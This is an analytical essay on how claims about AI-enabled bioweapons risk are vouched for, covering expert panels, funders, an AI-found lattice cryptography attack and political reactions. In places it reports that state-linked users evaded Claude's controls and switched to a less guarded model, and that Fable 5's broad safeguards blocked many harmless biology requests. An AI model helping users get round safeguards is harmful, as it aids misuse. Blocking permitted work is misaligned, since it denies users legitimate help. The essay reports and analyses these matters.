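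The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former Democratic senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, also relies heavily on donors. It brings experts together more than it tests models. It has argued that developers should offer the riskiest biological design tools only to vetted users. The non-profit that controls access to Microsoft's protein data began as an NTI project. Christine Wormuth, who became NTI's chief executive in 2025, was Biden's army secretary, so some Republicans may regard NTI as a Democratic body.

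The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with good records, and published their estimates in July 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but SecureBio's tests suggested that a model had already done it in April 2025. The mistake about timing is a reason to doubt the other estimates too, although the experts' figures were precise enough for someone to notice it.

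### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has broader backing than any institute, but it too is a review of existing research. The UK government commissioned it, according to the think tank IISD. The UK institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, jointly provide the report's secretariat, so a warning that comes from both the UK institute and the report does not come from two entirely separate sources.

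The overlap with AI companies matters more for biology. The report's best-known statement about it, that several companies could not rule out meaningful help to novices, comes from the companies' own tests, so citing the report as confirmation of those tests counts the same evidence twice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed a draft, as did RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final version. The 2025 edition had named the Commerce Department. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. This gives Americans who distrust foreign bodies an easy reason to ignore the report, even though many of its writers work at American universities.

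The report's contributors disagree with each other. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten human survival. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that people exaggerate such dangers. A finding that all three accept should carry unusual weight. But according to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views, so a reader can't assume that they all accept its claims about biological weapons. An earlier edition recorded an objection from Ireland's nominee, who thought its language made humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did.

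### The cryptographers' panel

Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about them appear to be hard even for quantum computers, so NIST based two of its new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on them. In 2026 an internal version of Claude found a new quantum attack on the type of lattice NIST used. Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. On the day of publication, a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

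The panel concluded that the attack does not currently threaten the two standards. Even against their weakest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack gains its advantage as each component of the lattice gets larger, but the standards increase security by adding more components of the same size. NIST, which was judging its own work, responded three days later. It said only that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards, without giving reasons (NIST, 2026).

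| Claim | Who vouched for it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| A new quantum attack on structured lattices exists | Anthropic | The papers, and a computer check of every step in the proofs |
| The attack is far too slow to break the standards | The panel and NIST | The panel's estimate, by repeating it |
| The same research found no better attack for ordinary computers | Anthropic | Nothing, without records of the search |
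| Other AI-found weaknesses affect encryption now in use | US and UK agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing, until someone publishes the details |

Anthropic wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Anthropic said when the papers came out that only AI models had done this. But any mathematician can repeat the comparison. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends further tests when AI has written the code. As an example of why the checks are worth having, it cites the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code.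 Three were retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had any Lean code.

Anthropic also reported negative results. It had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG attributed these results to Anthropic and called them "meaningful evidence" for the security of the less structured systems, but Martin reported the second as the panel's own finding. A panel can easily lend its name to a company's reassurance this way without repeating the search. The panel did ask AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. A biosecurity panel would need the same information to vouch for a test that found nothing.

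The panel's independence could also be questioned. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee, Steve Weis, announced the group and then clarified that it was not an Anthropic group. The group's website did not explain how it would choose what to review or how it would publish its findings. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly academics serving in a personal capacity, but doesn't say who, if anyone, pays for the work. Several members have spent much of their careers on lattices, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards, so they had some reason to be reassuring. Yet they also urged NIST to adopt more systems based on different mathematics, even if those systems are less efficient, and other cryptographers could check the most important part of their reasoning.

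### Weaknesses that stayed secret

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and said his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't say whether British experts had tested it, so his confirmation may add little to the American one.

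Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses and that they would not publish the methods. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, and a company would be unlikely to make it for a danger it had invented.

Outsiders tried to work out the secret anyway. On the day the NSA issued its new advice, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared it with the agency's standing recommendations and inferred that a widely used family of encryption methods was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, though the NSA's guidance did not say so. Advice about biological threats could reveal information in the same way. If a government suddenly told DNA suppliers to screen for one virus, or hospitals to stock one drug, people might guess what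 a secret test had found.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST's statement doesn't seem to address the secret discoveries, and that the experts who know about them are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST to speak publicly for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers have distrusted since the controversy over NIST's random number standard. But the government may be moving in the other direction, since he cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Such rules would give the government a large say in who could vouch for them.

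### Why biology has no equivalent of Lean

A computer cannot check a claim about uplift the way it can check a whole mathematical argument, because the claim concerns what people manage to do with living material, not what follows from definitions. Logic alone cannot settle whether volunteers working with a harmless virus are a good guide to real attackers.

Computers could do smaller jobs, such as recalculating a trial's statistics. A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its results, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A panel could later use the code to confirm that it had received the original. This would stop a company from changing an awkward score, but not from running a weak test. The closest thing to an independent check is a second team that repeats the test with its own questions and volunteers.

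Secrets about encryption also lose most of their danger once people have replaced the weak systems, though messages recorded earlier may still be at risk. Researchers can then publish the details, which lets everyone see whether the agencies were right. Vaccines help against some viruses, but nobody can update the human immune system the way they replace encryption, so a method for making a dangerous virus might have to stay secret for decades. The public might never find out whether the panel that vouched for it deserved to be believed.

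### Shared funders

Many of the groups that assess AI biorisk are funded by Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is one of the largest private funders of both biosecurity and AI safety. It gave the Johns Hopkins centre $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. Politico reported in 2023 that it had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. It has also supported NTI, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of its own founders, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic in 2025.

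Critics can argue that funding skews the evidence without accusing anyone of lying. A foundation that worries about catastrophes will tend to fund people who share the worry, while researchers who doubt it may find other work. Ten reports from its grantees could then share the same assumptions and errors, and so provide much less evidence than ten independent reports. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, came from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics on the left think talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does, and some on the right see a campaign for regulation.

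The institutes can reply that they usually disclose their funders, and that some of them, such as the Johns Hopkins centre, which opened in 1998, were worried about biological weapons long before chatbots existed. People may also agree because they have seen the same evidence and understood it correctly. RAND published its reassuring study of chatbots within months of the grants that Politico reported, although an alarming result would have suited a funder concerned about AI much better.

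Disclosure is the weaker part of this defence, because it lets readers see that two groups share a funder but doesn't make their errors independent. The groups' record of publishing unwelcome results gives readers a reason to take their reassurances especially seriously. It gives less support to their alarms, because a group can publish one null result and still choose its questions with a particular answer in mind. A promise to publish every trial, made before the first volunteer starts, would make both more credible. Money from AI companies or the Pentagon would also bring bias. Readers would have more reason to believe the field if several funders with conflicting interests paid for the same test.

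### A panel that both parties might believe

Most people already favor testing by "independent experts", but a panel that wants to persuade both parties has to name its members, and it would do better to choose people known to disagree. Under the rates used in the earlier table, if two attesters who lean towards alarm both raise an alarm, a listener whose estimate started at 20% should move only to 33%. If one of them leans towards reassurance and both still raise the alarm, the listener should move to 84%. Reassurance from both members of the mixed pair would lower the estimate to about 1%. These figures assume the two reach their conclusions separately, so the members should write down their views before they meet.

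A panel can include both parties and still lack a balance of views on the science. The private Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense began in 2014 under Joe Lieberman, a former senator who had been a Democrat, and Tom Ridge, a former Republican governor. It had members from both parties but took money from Open Philanthropy. A panel on AI needs some members whom each party's voters recognize as their own, and others who disagree about the science. Critics should probably be allowed to nominate a few of the members.

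A panel is also more credible if a member has something to lose from its conclusions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which might escape the immune system. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that research. The group also published a long technical report so that others could examine its reasoning.

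Panel members with opposing views may never agree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent several weeks discussing the risk of catastrophe. They ended almost as far apart as they had started, though with a clearer idea of what they disagreed about. A panel that had to reach consensus might produce nothing, or a statement vague enough for both sides to sign. Panels should instead publish their votes, as the NSABB did on bird flu, and let each member give a probability. Dissenters could explain in general terms whether they objected to the test, the interpretation or the wording, without revealing anything dangerous.

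The panel should publish its terms before it sees any results, including who is paying, what evidence the company or agency has promised to show, and who can remove text for security reasons. The final report should list what the panel asked for and didn't get. If the company could cancel publication after seeing a draft, readers would wonder how many alarming reports it had stopped. A fixed publication date would prevent that by requiring the panel to release at least its votes and a short conclusion, whatever it found.

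Security clearances could still undermine a panel's independence, because a government that decides who may see the evidence can keep out its critics without editing the report. To limit this risk, congressional leaders of both parties could each nominate some of the members, and the panel could publish how many nominees the government denied access. Nobody has tested whether voters would notice any of this. Many would probably hear only that a panel had reached a conclusion, along with the name of one member they already knew.

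## How AI biorisk claims have been received so far

No panel of that kind has yet ruled on an AI biorisk claim. Since 2023, most of the prominent claims have come from AI companies, and politicians and specialists have responded in hearings, letters, interviews and social media posts. These responses show their positions and whom they cited, but not what persuaded them. Senators, for example, had reason to welcome or ignore a warning depending on whether they already wanted to regulate AI companies.

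### A warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that his company had spent six months studying how AI might help people misuse biology. He said AI systems could already fill in some steps that normally require specialist knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they could fill in all the missing steps, unless developers added safeguards.

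Amodei gave the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He said the officials Anthropic had briefed all found the results "disquieting", but he didn't name them, so the public heard about their reaction only from the company. He named only one supporter, RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny, who had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March.

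Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), but their opening statements differed (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, praised the witnesses' "objective fact-based views" and repeated their two-year timeline for the worst biological dangers. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, also wanted Congress to act, but he talked about the power of Google, Microsoft and Meta and never mentioned biology. He noted that many such companies had invested in the businesses under discussion.

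### The first trials

The first published trials gave Amodei's warning little support. RAND's January 2024 study found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot, although RAND's chief executive had shared Amodei's concern. RAND didn't name the chatbots it tested.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. It randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, its best model at the time. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither result was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for many comparisons, and the company called the improvement mild at most. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, argued that the correction had hidden a worrying result for the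 biologists, so OpenAI's reassurance met the same suspicion as companies' warnings have.

In December 2023, after reports that NIST planned to work with RAND, leaders of both parties on the House science committee complained to NIST that AI safety research was often self-referential and had not faced proper criticism from subject experts.

### Precautions without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that in internal tests the model had been better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he added that someone could try to make "something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. Anthropic was more cautious in its own announcement, saying it was not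 sure the model needed the stronger safeguards and might relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It later credited the UK institute with finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Those findings were outside evidence about the safeguards, but not about how dangerous the model would be without them. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre appears to have published a judgment on whether either company's model had crossed that company's danger threshold.

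The Trump administration acknowledged the risk that month. Its AI Action Plan warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. It proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and having the US testing centre work with security agencies to evaluate models. The plan gave no test results, so readers had to take the administration's word or rely on what they already believed.

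Republicans in Congress cited the president more than the companies. *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025), a press release from the Republican majority of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, quotes Russ Fulcher of Idaho asking which parts of Trump's May 2025 executive order would stop "these threats". A witness, Dr. Pannu, replied that the order called on Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The release quotes no Democrats, so it can't show how they responded.

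Executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also backed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA, according to *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). People can support this policy without trusting any of those companies, because an attacker may need synthetic DNA whether or not a chatbot helped. Even so, a bipartisan Senate bill on screening made no progress between January and October 2026.

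### The warnings of 2026

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) said the company's tests showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. By Anthropic's account, Amodei's forecast from three years earlier had been roughly right, but the company had both made the forecast and judged the result.

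The announcement gave no test scores. For outside support, Anthropic cited the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, which says that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that dangerous users exist, but not that Fable would help them.

Two weeks later, Steph Guerra, lead author of a new RAND report, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Anthropic and Guerra may both be right, since a model could help with some steps and still fall short of most thresholds. But someone who trusted both would have struggled to know how worried to be.

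In September, Anthropic described the five cases of possible biological misuse in a report. Before releasing it, the company showed it to Weber and to Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who was briefly director of the CDC in 2025. Monarez told The New York Times that the findings were real-world evidence of bad actors covertly trying to use advanced AI. Democrats who distrust the CDC's current leaders might listen to her, but she and Weber both worked in the Obama administration, which could put off Republicans.

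Anthropic's conclusion was milder than either reviewer's. The company saw the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states were evading its controls. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote it as saying the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". None of the biological cases involved Fable, so they could not confirm August's claim about it. Anthropic said it had shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but no agency appears to have publicly confirmed its interpretation. The US testing centre's reports were still restricted.

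The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". It places Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, on the other side of the debate because he wants Congress to stand up to "Big Tech oligarchs". Yet Sanders hardly trusts the companies either, and he listed dangers to the economy, privacy, democracy and children, but not the danger of biological weapons.

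On 23 September, Amodei asked the UN Security Council to back an agreement against using AI to build biological weapons, along with common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the technology leaders who had spoken, "We cannot ignore them because they are right". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure, a position that does not require denying the danger (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). In Britain, ministers from both main parties have accepted the biological risk. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, warned in October 2023 that AI could make biological weapons easier to build.

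### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control over the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. Sacks was responding to a post about AI in general by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Three months earlier, he and two other officials had signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan, which warns about biological risk, so he was evidently willing to sign such a warning without trusting Anthropic.

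Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the LinkedIn co-founder defended the company. Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably did little to reassure Republicans. Amodei aligned himself with JD Vance, whom Republicans are more likely to trust.

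The charge of regulatory capture is plausible in some respects. Large companies can afford compulsory tests more easily than start-ups can. In 2023, Amodei asked for such tests and warned that bad actors might repurpose open-source models, which compete with his company's products. A company that already restricts its own model also benefits if the law makes its rivals do the same. Gounder reports that in one of the September cases, a group that Claude had refused to help took its request to another company's model, which had weaker safeguards.

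The main answer to the charge is that safeguards drive away customers. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model, Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes complaints that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. The August update cut the number of requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%, but Fable still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic itself said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

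That is a real sacrifice, though its size is unclear. Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales, and blocked users still got answers from another of its models. The company said waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months, so the broad block let it sell the model to everyone else sooner. The 2025 safeguards were narrower and probably cost less.

Costly safeguards are better evidence that a company believes its warning than that the warning is correct. But they give listeners a reason to take the warning more seriously, because they suggest that the company isn't exaggerating for its own benefit.

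Trump's argument in September 2026 was almost the opposite of Sacks's. In a post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. But if regulation would bankrupt the companies, their warnings go against their interests and deserve more weight.

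### Specialists

Many specialists think AI increases biorisk, but they disagree about how much and from whom. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 study by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, which surveyed over 100 national security specialists. It found that 70% thought AI already made a bioweapon meaningfully more likely or would within two to three years. The figure combines both answers, so it doesn't show how many thought AI had already raised the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much disagreement about how seriously to take such threats, especially those from people acting alone.

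In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) doubt that the need for hands-on skill is a barrier, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult laboratory work, but growing a virus requires different skills.

The September cases also divided specialists. One expert told Gounder that the users could be legitimate scientists evading geographical blocks to get the same help as their American and European colleagues. Koblentz thought the use of dummy accounts and intermediaries could indicate either a secret programme or ordinary ambition. In a separate 30-day search, Anthropic had found about 35 biological research efforts associated with "adversarial state institutions" and considered most of them ordinary civilian science. The first expert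 asked for anonymity because the subject is politically sensitive, so public statements may understate how many specialists have doubts.

Several specialists want someone other than the AI companies to check the companies' models. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know the most powerful models are being reviewed for national security risks. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026), a former Biden adviser, asks for independent evaluators to test models before release. He also wants governments to agree in advance on how they would respond if, for example, someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that previously required an expert. Someone would still have to establish that this had happened.

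### Agreement on the risk but not on the attester

Blumenthal and Hawley were still working together in September 2026, when they pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. But they cited AI agents that had hacked into websites rather than biology, so their letter is poor evidence that biorisk claims had persuaded them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that burdensome rules could smother innovation.

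On 6 October, about three weeks after his "hoax" post, Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that covers biosecurity among other risks. He may have changed his mind, or he may have seen it as a way to avoid legislation.

| Who | Date | Position on biological risk | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | July 2023 | Substantial within two to three years | Outside and government testers, overseen by NIST |
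| Blumenthal | July 2023 | Severe dangers possible within two years | Preferably a new agency, or objective third parties |
| Trump administration's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens | The US testing centre and security agencies |
| Miliband | September 2026 | Technology leaders' warnings about AI are right | Testers working to one set of global standards |
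| White House accord | October 2026 | One of several risks to control | Mainly the companies, with independent assessments |
| Panjabi | October 2026 | Serious, though physical barriers remain | Independent evaluators |

The accord also calls for internal monitoring and oversight by company boards. According to Panjabi, it leaves companies largely responsible for choosing the safeguards and deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. That gives the most responsibility to the companies, whose word Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders trust least.
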